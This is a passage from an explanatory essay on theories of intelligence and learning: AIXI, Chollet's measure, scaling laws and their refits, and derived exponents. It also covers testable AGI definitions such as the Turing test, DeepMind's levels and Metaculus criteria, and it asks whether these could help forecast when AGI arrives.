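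While AIXI follows the policy, the normal world and the threatening one look identical, so no observation can lower the 99 percent probability it gives the threatening one. If rewards run from 0 to 1, departing from the policy is worth at most about 0.0099, because there is only about a 1 percent chance that any reward will follow. AIXI will therefore keep to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and it will never discover that the threat was empty. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the policy gets every third one right, AIXI will get a third of them right, while an agent that tossed a coin would get about half.

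Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior (a prior is the probabilities an agent starts with). With such a prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary measure, and on a rigged measure, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a cut-down, computable version of AIXI from ever acting. Leike and Hutter, AIXI's inventor, concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of machine.

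The machines in the 2015 proofs are contrived, and defenders of the measure can answer that nobody would choose them. Legg and Hutter recognized in 2007 that changing the machine could change the order of agents. They proposed allowing only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But excluding contrived machines on principle requires a definition of a natural machine, and attempts to find one have so far failed. Markus Müller looked for a stable way to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that none exists. Another idea is to accept a machine only if a short translation program connects it with an ordinary one, but this leaves open which machine counts as ordinary. It may also exclude few contrived machines, because by Leike and Hutter's formula the dogmatic machine in the example needs only 7 extra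 bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Translating in the other direction requires a longer program, because it has to specify the foolish policy.

Another reply is to change the agent so that it explores. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks one of its candidate environments at random, favoring the likelier ones, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Such an agent would eventually test the threat. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that this kind of exploration can ease AIXI's troubles. But exploring can be dangerous, because some threats are real. Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent, which learns to act well on average whatever the reference machine, has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration also fixes only the agent, and the measure of intelligence still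 needs a reference machine.

Universal intelligence is a serious attempt at a theory, but it falls short of Rutherford's atom. AIXI does suggest that intelligence might consist of prediction and planning, but an agent's score depends only on its results. Legg and Hutter say they would count a gigantic look-up table of prepared answers as intelligent if it performed well enough. Two laboratories could not expect to give the same agent the same score unless they had first agreed on a reference machine, and even then they could only estimate it. The theory also offers theorems rather than predictions that might fail. One theorem limits how many mistakes an ideal predictor will make, and no test of a crow or a chatbot could prove it wrong. Rutherford's theory could have failed a test, because it predicted nine times as many flashes at 60 degrees as at 120, and Geiger and Marsden might have counted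 only four times as many.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

The best-known rival definition comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. He objected to tests of skill because developers can make a system skilled at any task they know of in advance, either by building in the knowledge or by training on unlimited data, without giving it much intelligence.

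Chollet also rejects a single scale for all possible minds. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when psychologists asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule of always going next to the farthest point. Chollet takes this as a sign that human intelligence is broad but fitted to human problems. Anyone measuring intelligence therefore has to specify the range of tasks, and he thinks that for AI these should be tasks that matter to people.

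In simplified form, each task adds to a system's intelligence the amount

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the total is an average over the chosen tasks. The last three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the part of that program's information that the system has at the start. Experience is the part that it takes in during training, counting only what is both relevant and new to it. Generalisation difficulty is the part still missing from the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

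Chollet illustrates the missing part with points on a line. A system learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on a new point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the answer right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. The shortest rule that fits past data can therefore predict new data poorly. This example doesn't refute AIXI's use of Occam's razor, because AIXI also keeps the longer explanations and only gives them less weight.

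Suppose two systems learn a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. Both start with 200 relevant bits, but one masters the task after taking in 300 more and the other after 800. Leaving aside the value of the task and the level of skill, which are the same for both, the formula gives the first system a score of 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second a score of 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

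Nobody can compute these bit counts for a real system because they depend on Kolmogorov complexities, the lengths of shortest programs. Legg and Hutter's definition has the same problem, and Chollet suggests that developers aim for a computable approximation of his formula. Someone must also decide how much weight to give each task and how much skill counts as solving it, and Chollet calls both decisions subjective. A fair comparison with people requires a list of what people know at birth, which psychologists have not completed. Chollet uses a theory that lists four kinds of inborn knowledge: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and elementary geometry. His formula also leaves out energy and computing time, which Kelly wants a theory to cover, although Chollet says that others could add them.

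Chollet hopes his definition of intelligence is useful and doesn't claim it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. As a theory in Rutherford's sense, Chollet's definition explains less than AIXI about what intelligence consists of, because he treats the strategies by which people learn as a black box. His formula doesn't produce a number that two laboratories could compare, so it makes no numerical predictions. The definition has been more useful as advice on how to design tests. Chollet followed that advice when he made ARC, a set of puzzles that researchers score by the share solved rather than by his formula.

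### A proposal from physics

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent merely because its brain is smaller. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) instead defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, analogous to Carnot's limit for engines.

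Peter Fagan, of the University of Edinburgh, builds on the physicist Rolf Landauer's 1961 principle that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Fagan extends the principle to other conserved quantities, such as electric charge and angular momentum. He then defines intelligence as the goal-directed work that an agent brings about per nat of information it irreversibly processes. A nat is about 1.44 bits. He subtracts any work that would have happened if the agent had stayed passive.

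This at least gives a quantity with physical units, and the principle sets limits on it. At body temperature, the 25 watts that a brain uses could erase at most about 6 × 10²¹ nats a second. But to calculate a person's intelligence, someone would have to find out how many nats the brain actually processes irreversibly and decide which of the person's effects on the world serve a goal. The result also depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the agent. A float switch that opens a floodgate when the water rises would seem to score extremely high, possibly higher than the engineer who installed it, because it releases a great deal of work for very little information.

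The support that Fagan describes for his framework is mathematical. He derives from it the Lindblad equation, which physicists already use for quantum systems that interact with their surroundings. With an added hypothesis about gravity, he also derives Einstein's field equations in a limiting case. These results can at best show that the framework agrees with accepted physics, not that work per nat has anything to do with intelligence. To test that link, researchers could measure work per nat in crows and pigeons, for example, and see whether the birds that solve more problems have the higher figure. Of the three definitions, this one has the least evidence that it is about intelligence, although it comes closest to the form of a theory like Rutherford's because it offers a physical account of intelligence and a quantity that laboratories might one day measure.

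### Whether any of these definitions yields a date

Legg and Veness argue that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines will lack reliable ways to measure their progress. If a definition could be used to score both people and each year's best machine, forecasters would have the agreed scale they need.

None of the three definitions has supplied those scores. Legg and Hutter could not say how well a person would do on their measure. People should manage very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. The measure therefore has no known score for human-level intelligence, which is the level AGI forecasters ask about. The formulas also don't describe how quickly engineers improve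 their machines.

The definition of intelligence affects what a forecast predicts. Suppose a company trains a machine on enormous amounts of data from every existing occupation, until it can do all of them as well as people can. Many forecasters would say that AGI had arrived. By Chollet's formula, the machine might still be much less intelligent than a person, because it needed much more experience to learn each job. Chollet would expect it to struggle with an occupation created after its training. A forecaster who shared his definition would be predicting a different machine, which might take many more years to arrive.

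## Theories of how neural networks learn

A definition of intelligence doesn't explain how a machine becomes intelligent. Some researchers study learning without defining intelligence, and several of them believe a theory of learning is already forming.

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple calculations. The results depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, and a large network has hundreds of billions of them. Training begins with random weights. A program measures the network's error, called the loss, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes and repeats the process. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the changes. Training a network with many layers of calculations is called deep learning.

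Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call the theory they expect "learning mechanics" because it would describe how weights move during training, much as mechanics describes how objects move under forces. Anyone who trains a network can record every weight at every step and repeat the experiment with one thing changed. This is a great advantage over Rutherford, who had to infer the nucleus from the flashes of light that Geiger and Marsden counted. The rules of training are known exactly, but a theory is difficult because billions of weights affect one another at once.

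### What researchers can already calculate

Simon and colleagues collect five kinds of evidence that a theory is possible, and the simplest comes from networks stripped down until someone can solve their equations. A deep linear network only multiplies its input by one table of weights after another. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and his co-authors showed that, under certain starting conditions, such a network learns the separate components of a task independently, strongest first. With two layers, the amount u that it has learned of a component of strength s grows as

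du/dt = 2u(s − u)

So u rises slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levels off. If u starts at 0.001, a component of strength 2 reaches the halfway point in about 55 percent of the time a component of strength 1 takes. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, though nobody can solve their equations this way.

Other results come from studying networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer, much as physicists assume infinitely many particles when they derive the laws of gases. Theorists found that such a network learns in one of two ways, depending on how they scale its output. In "lazy" learning, each weight hardly moves, but the many tiny changes add up to a different output. In "rich" learning, the neurons reorganise around features of the data. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one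 with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons grew and gathered around the three directions that mattered. When they multiplied it by 30, the neurons barely moved, even though the loss fell.

Researchers have also found regularities by measurement alone. One concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is how strongly it curves as the weights change. Suppose a single weight is a distance x from its best value, the curvature is h and the learning rate is η. One training step changes x to (1 − ηh)x. If h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. When researchers train typical networks on all their data at once, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Theorists can largely explain why it stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

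The most practical results concern the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so a value found on a small model is too high for a wider one. Calculations about very wide networks showed how to rescale the settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can now tune the learning rate on a small, cheap model and use the same value on a large, expensive one.

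The remaining evidence is that different networks often end up alike. Two image generators with different designs, trained on the same pictures and started from the same random noise, can produce nearly identical images. If design matters so little, a simple theory may cover many designs. Some evidence also suggests that language and vision models represent things in more similar ways as they improve, but it is weaker because the result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

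Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for a mature theory. It should start from the basic equations of training, make exact mathematical statements and agree with repeatable experiments. It should describe the training process, the network's internal workings and its final weights together, yet be simple enough to give insight. It should also be useful to engineers and state where it stops working. No existing theory meets all seven requirements. Simon and colleagues admit that engineers still use training methods found mostly by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work.

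### Objections to the project

Simon and colleagues argue that decades of searching for a theory of neural networks don't show that there is none to find. The networks worth explaining are recent, many more people now work on the problem, and major sciences usually took decades to develop. The history of the atom supports the last point. They also argue that a partial theory can help before anyone has a complete one, as the work on learning rates does. This is their answer to sceptics who object that theorists understand only toy models and that an LLM is far too complicated. They add that knowing matter is made of atoms helps scientists who never calculate anything about a single atom.

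Some critics say that the data explains how networks learn, since a network can only learn patterns that are in its data. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is needed and include it in their project. They also respond to the worry that AI will work out the theory of deep learning before people can. They think AI is unlikely to solve it suddenly and alone, and they expect human experts to stay involved. This response is less convincing, because it is a forecast about the abilities of future AI, and the theory that might justify it doesn't exist yet.

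Another objection, which bears directly on AGI, is that a model's behavior is what matters, and a theory of weights is too fine-grained to explain it. Simon and colleagues reply by dividing the study of networks into physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the parts of a trained network that carry out particular functions. The psychology covers a model's personality, goals and capabilities. AGI forecasters want to know about capabilities, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics is the farthest from psychology.

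### The scaling laws

The best-known regularity in deep learning connects the loss of a language model to the resources its developers put in. These models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over a large sample of text. A common scaling law for this average is

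loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The other terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and a finite amount of text. Researchers find the five constants E, A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to their losses.

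In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind did this with more than 400 models, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. They published the fit

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

and trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Since e^1.94 is about 7, such a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones.

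The original Chinchilla fit has been superseded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their curve fitted these points much better than the original had. They also noticed that Hoffmann's team had reported an uncertainty range only 0.001 wide for the rate at which the best model size grows with computing power. A range that narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers then found the cause. The team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early.

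The table gives both fits for Chinchilla, and for an imaginary model with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the text.

| | E | Penalty for model size | Penalty for text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 fit | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 fit | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 100 times both, 2022 fit | 1.69 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |
| 100 times both, 2024 fit | 1.82 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.85 |

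The 2022 and 2024 fits predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but different losses for the larger model. The 2022 fit predicts a loss of 1.75 for it, which is below the 1.82 that the 2024 fit sets as the minimum for a model of any size.

The two fits also imply different balances of parameters and text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so 1 percent more parameters takes about as much compute as 1 percent more text, and a well-planned model gains equally from either. On the 2024 fit, each would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.00028. On the 2022 fit, the parameters would lower it by 0.00028 and the text by 0.00046, which would mean that Chinchilla should have had more text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter under the faulty fit and about 20 under theirs. Hoffmann's team used about 20, because two other methods had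 given them the right answer. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) has since confirmed from another of the original charts that the uncertainty range should be more than forty times wider. The main finding still holds, that developers should increase parameters and text at about the same rate.

Extrapolating far beyond the data remains risky even after that mistake is corrected. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (October 2026) used the standard method to fit the same kind of formula to four published sets of training runs. They then looked for other curves that fitted each set at least as well, and compared their predictions for models trained with up to 300 times more computation than any in the data. Depending on the dataset, the most pessimistic curve predicted that reaching a given loss would take 14 to 146 times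 as much computation as the most optimistic curve predicted. If a company's computing power grew fourfold a year, it would take nearly two years to grow by a factor of 14 and more than three and a half to grow by a factor of 146.

These are the extremes, so a typical error should be smaller. Part of the spread also arises because the standard method often misses the best fit, but better fitting does not always solve the problem. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves, both within 1 percent of the best possible fit, that differed by a factor of about 75.

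### Why a predicted loss is not a predicted ability

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave a forecaster of AGI with little to go on, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose that one token in 5,000 is the answer to a problem in arithmetic. A model that can't do arithmetic gives the right answer a probability of 1 percent, and one that can gives it 99 percent. Learning arithmetic then lowers the average loss by

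ln(0.99 / 0.01) / 5,000 ≈ 0.0009

The two Chinchilla fits' predictions for a model that already exists differ by about forty times as much. A predicted loss of 1.85 doesn't show whether the model could do arithmetic, because a model could reach the same loss by getting slightly better at spelling and football scores.

Long tasks add another difficulty, because steady improvement on single steps can look like the sudden arrival of an ability. If a task has 100 steps and every one must be right, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete the task in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 99 percent accuracy per step, it will succeed in 37 percent of attempts, and at 99.9 percent, in 90 percent. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. A model that checks its work will do better, but the scaling law does not predict by how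 much.

The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and solve problems, and N and D don't measure how well this later training works. Two models with the same loss after the first stage can end up with quite different abilities.

A forecaster can try to link loss to ability by testing existing models on tasks and plotting their scores against their losses. This may work well for models similar to those tested. But the curve is another empirical fit, and its errors add to those in the predicted loss. It also can't cover tasks that every model so far has failed, because scores of zero don't show at what loss models will start to succeed. AGI would have to do many such tasks. Simon and colleagues list ten questions that they expect researchers in learning mechanics to answer within a decade, including why some training methods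 work better than others and whether anyone can predict the exponents of scaling laws. None of the ten is about how low a model's loss must be before it can do a given job.

### Deriving an exponent from the statistics of language

The Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli wants a wider science covering brains as well as machines. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), he proposes using the mathematics of complex physical systems to explain how networks learn, and taking clues from the brain to make them more efficient. He also wants to run the brain's methods of calculation on quantum hardware and to build computer models of brains that researchers can experiment on.

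He takes his test of understanding from Richard Feynman, who suggested that people understand a physical system if they can predict something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Anyone can find out what a network will do by training it, but understanding it in Feynman's sense requires knowing something about the result beforehand. Forecasters need that kind of knowledge about models that nobody has built.

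Ganguli and three co-authors have managed this in one case. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that a word gives some information about the words that come after it, but less and less with distance. They measure the strength of the connection between tokens n places apart and find that it falls roughly as 1/n^β. In a training text of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent connections of about 1/√P. The network can learn a real connection only if it stands out from these, so the greatest distance over which it can usefully look back is where the two are equal:

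1 / n^β = 1 / √P, which gives n = P^(1/(2β))

The other measurement is how much it helps to see more of the preceding text. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as 1/n^γ. Putting the greatest useful distance in place of n, they predict that the part of the loss that more text can remove will fall as

1 / P^(γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, the researchers measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, so the exponent should be 0.325/1.76, or about 0.185. Ten times more text should then remove 35 percent of the removable loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent should be about 0.141 and the reduction 28 percent. When they trained networks on increasing amounts of each text, the losses fell at close to the predicted rates. The measured exponents matched the predictions within the margins of error, except when the researchers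 included the largest TinyStories datasets. They had expected the theory to fail there because the networks could not look back far enough in the text.

The theory fits these results without adjustment, which makes it the closest thing in the field to Rutherford's scattering law. Cagnetta and colleagues had to use trained networks to measure γ, so the theory does not quite predict the results from language alone. They answer this objection fairly well by showing that networks of several designs give nearly the same value. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever text is within its reach, which they expect to be false of shallow networks.

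The tests were small, with networks learning to look back over a few tens of tokens, while current LLMs can take in 100,000 or more. The theory also covers only the effect of more text, not of more parameters or computation. Its exponents are well below those in the Chinchilla fits, where the exponent for text is 0.28 or 0.37, but the exponent depends on the text, so these results don't contradict each other. A harder test would be to measure γ and β on the kind of text that AI companies use, publish the predicted exponent, and then compare it with a large model's results.

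Ganguli also notes that an LLM trains on about ten trillion words, 100,000 times as many as the roughly 100 million a person encounters. By Chollet's definition, that would count heavily against the machine. Ganguli then compares the brain's 20 watts with the tens of megawatts used to train an LLM, about a million times as much power. The gap in total energy is smaller because a brain takes longer to learn. A brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, while a 100-day training run at 20 megawatts uses 48,000 megawatt-hours, about 14,000 times as much.

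These gaps are the sort of figures Kelly asks for. They measure how much room there is for improvement, but not how far away AGI is. An airliner burns far more energy than a goose and still carries people across the Atlantic. Similarly, a company with enough text and electricity might build a machine with human ability without closing either gap. It's also possible that a machine that learned as efficiently as a child would still be unable to do most jobs.

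### Poggio's two principles

Tomaso Poggio looks for principles that brains and machines share. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) propose two, which they call sparse compositionality and genericity.

Sparse compositionality means that a complicated task can be built from small steps, each of which needs only a few inputs. For example, an arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no for every setting of 30 switches requires a full table of 2³⁰ entries, more than a billion. But a rule that gives a yes when an odd number of switches are on can be computed in 29 steps. Each step combines the answer so far with one more switch and needs a table of only four entries, so the whole rule takes 116. Poggio and Gabrieli argue that every task a computer can do efficiently breaks down in this way, and that deep networks succeed because their layers can copy this structure.

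A network may be able to represent a rule but unable to learn it from examples. Under the odd-number rule, knowing the positions of any 29 switches doesn't help predict the answer. Training works by small improvements, but a network that has got only part of this rule right does no better than guessing, so training has no signal to follow. If the rule is instead to say yes when more than half the switches are on, each switch's position is weak evidence about the answer, and a network can start by learning from that. Genericity is the claim that the tasks we care about are like this second rule and contain simple signals that training can find.

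Poggio has not settled how certain this claim is. In the January essay, he and Gabrieli call genericity a conjecture and the less established of the two principles. *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (Poggio, 2026), a draft book dated March, calls both principles "logical inevitabilities" in its prologue but also has a chapter on the genericity conjecture, with a section on its missing ingredients. The January description seems right. Mathematics can show that functions without simple signals are in some sense exceptional, but whether running a company or proving a new theorem is exceptional in that way is an empirical question.

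Sparse compositionality has firmer support, but it is too general to help predict when AI advances will happen. It applies to everything a computer can do efficiently, which includes what LLMs do now and whatever AGI would do. Genericity might be more useful. If researchers could measure the strength of a task's simple signals, they might be able to calculate how many examples a network would need to learn it, and so predict which jobs machines will learn late.

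### Kepler, Boyle and Rutherford

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with the laws of Johannes Kepler and Robert Boyle, which were also found by measurement and explained later. Kepler announced in 1619 that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 5.2^1.5, or about 11.9, Earth years, which matches observation. Newton explained this law 68 years later. Until then, astronomers could predict where planets would be without knowing what moved them, as the Babylonians had done with eclipses.

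Scaling laws are more like Boyle's law than Kepler's. Kepler's law held for every known planet with the same constant, whereas researchers have to refit the constants of a scaling law when the training text or the design of the network changes. Boyle found that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, which is accurate for air at ordinary pressures but fails when the gas is strongly compressed. Nobody could have worked out from Boyle's measurements where the law would fail. AI companies are in a similar position when they plan models far larger than any they have trained, because equally good fits to the existing data give different predictions at that size.

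The derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues goes further because it gets a number from an account of what limits the network, as Rutherford got his from a charge at the centre of the atom. Learning mechanics has two things that the mathematical definitions of intelligence lack: a quantity that two laboratories can measure and agree on, provided they use the same test text and tokens, and predictions that can fail. But it doesn't explain what intelligence consists of, and it applies equally to a network that can only tell cats from dogs. If it succeeds, it will be a theory of learning comparable to Rutherford's atom, but people could still disagree about what intelligence is.

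To help forecast when AGI will arrive, such a theory would have to predict what models can do. Before a company trained a model, a theorist would need to use the planned text, size and later training to predict what share of, say, an accountant's tasks it would complete, and publish the figure with a margin of error. If several such predictions proved correct on tasks that earlier models had failed, theorists could use the same method to estimate how much computation it would take to match people at every occupation on a list.

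That estimate would not have to be very exact to be useful. Suppose it were 1,000 times the computation used in today's largest training run, and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If computing power kept growing fourfold a year and methods stayed the same, the required amount would be available in about five years, with a range of 3.3 to 6.6 years. Better methods would bring the date forward, and a shortage of money or electricity would delay it. But the factor of 1,000 is made up, and no existing theory of learning can supply the real one.

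## Definitions of AGI that can be tested

Forecasters don't yet have a theory of learning that they could use to calculate how much more computation AGI would take. They can still make forecasts that will turn out right or wrong if they name a test in advance. This approach requires them to agree on what would count as the arrival of AGI, but not on what intelligence is.

### Turing's imitation game

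Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss. In 1950 he proposed replacing it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

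Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games with 126 psychology students and 158 paid participants from an online research site. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes texting with a person and an AI system side by side, then chose which one was human. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it had the right instructions. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56 percent of its games. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, won only 23 percent, so the interrogators weren't just guessing.

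The instructions that worked told GPT-4.5 to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. When Jones and Bergen told the same model only to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36 percent of its games. The interrogators rarely tested its abilities. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent. Interrogators who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were among the most often right.

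Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine is, and intelligence only indirectly. They add that stylistic tricks can't fully explain GPT-4.5's success, since it had to seem more human than an actual human. That is true, but a real student making small talk for five minutes also has little chance to show intelligence.

Turing named the test for his forecast, so anyone can check that the forecast was wrong. How wrong depends on the pass mark. If the machine has to do as well as the person, the first solid pass came in 2025, about 25 years late. Turing's own figure was that judges would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 percent of the time, so a machine needs to fool them in only 30 percent of games. A chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy reportedly fooled 10 of 30 judges in London in 2014, and GPT-4.5 would have passed by this mark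 without its persona. The choice between two reasonable pass marks moves the date by 11 years, and few people thought AGI had arrived in either year.

### Economic value and percentiles

More recent definitions are based on work or mental ability instead of conversation. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the wording matters commercially because Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to support building AGI.

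To apply the charter's definition, someone would have to list the work that people are paid for, weight each kind by its value and add up the kinds that the machine does better. The charter doesn't provide the list or the weights, or specify which year's work to count. Suppose that desk work makes up 60 percent of the value and physical work 40 percent. A machine that outperforms people at 80 percent of desk work and at no physical work reaches 48 percent, so it isn't AGI. At 85 percent of desk work it reaches 51 percent and qualifies. If only desk work counts, it qualifies once it outperforms people at more than half of that work. The year matters too. Around 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and machines now do most of what those people did, so today's machines would do fairly well on a list from that time.

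In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI similarly to OpenAI but emphasise measurable tasks rather than autonomy. A machine that did most jobs well but needed people to set its goals might count as AGI under RAND's definition but not under OpenAI's.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, which grade a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of non-physical tasks it covers. An "Emerging AGI" matches or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most tasks, and the higher levels require a system to beat 90, 99 and 100 percent of skilled adults. Only people who have the relevant skill count, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people fluent in English.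 The researchers placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging". Aguilera Briones (2026) compares rival definitions in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* and notes that "Competent" is the level closest to what most people have meant by AGI.

The choice of tasks also matters here. A system that beats the median at 60 of 100 tasks is Competent, but if someone adds 40 tasks that it fails, it beats the median at only 60 of 140, or 43 percent, and no longer qualifies. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* makes the general point that people can argue about which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

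### Ten domains of mental ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists have built from about a century of test results. The list has ten domains worth 10 percent each, and a system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI.

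| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained are for vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked entirely. Neither model earned anything for storing long-term memories, such as remembering on Tuesday what a colleague asked for on Monday. Developers compensate by giving a model more text to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide the problem and will fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Both models also got nothing for accurate recall, because they often made things up.

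Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic value out of their definition. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can earn $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to check, but it doesn't establish intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six abilities in the human theory that the ten domains omit, including touch, smell and coordinated movement. A machine could therefore score 100 percent without being able to do physical tasks such as fitting a tap.

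Anyone can use the list to grade a system, but two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give only sample questions, so that developers can't pass by training on a fixed set. They concede that weighting the ten scores equally is one choice among many. They also warn that a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they advise reporting all ten scores and not only the total.

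*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to correct the total by using geometric means, which multiply scores instead of adding them. GPT-4 has full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, which is culture. The ordinary average is 80, while the published geometric mean is 6.3. A true geometric mean would be zero, because a single zero wipes out the whole product, so the calculation must use some tiny number in its place. The published figure is what results from 0.0001:

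(100⁴ × 0.0001)^(1/5) ≈ 6.3

Replacing 0.0001 with 1 would change the answer to 39.8. This method lowers the score for gaps, as it should, but the size of the penalty depends on an arbitrary number.

Newer scores would help forecasters more than a new average. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### The two Metaculus questions

The forecasting website Metaculus has to write down exactly what would settle a question, because its users want to know whose forecasts were right. It has two questions about general AI, both from 2020. The easier one appears in an early form as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. A single system has to:

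- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for text-only conversation that no program ever won;
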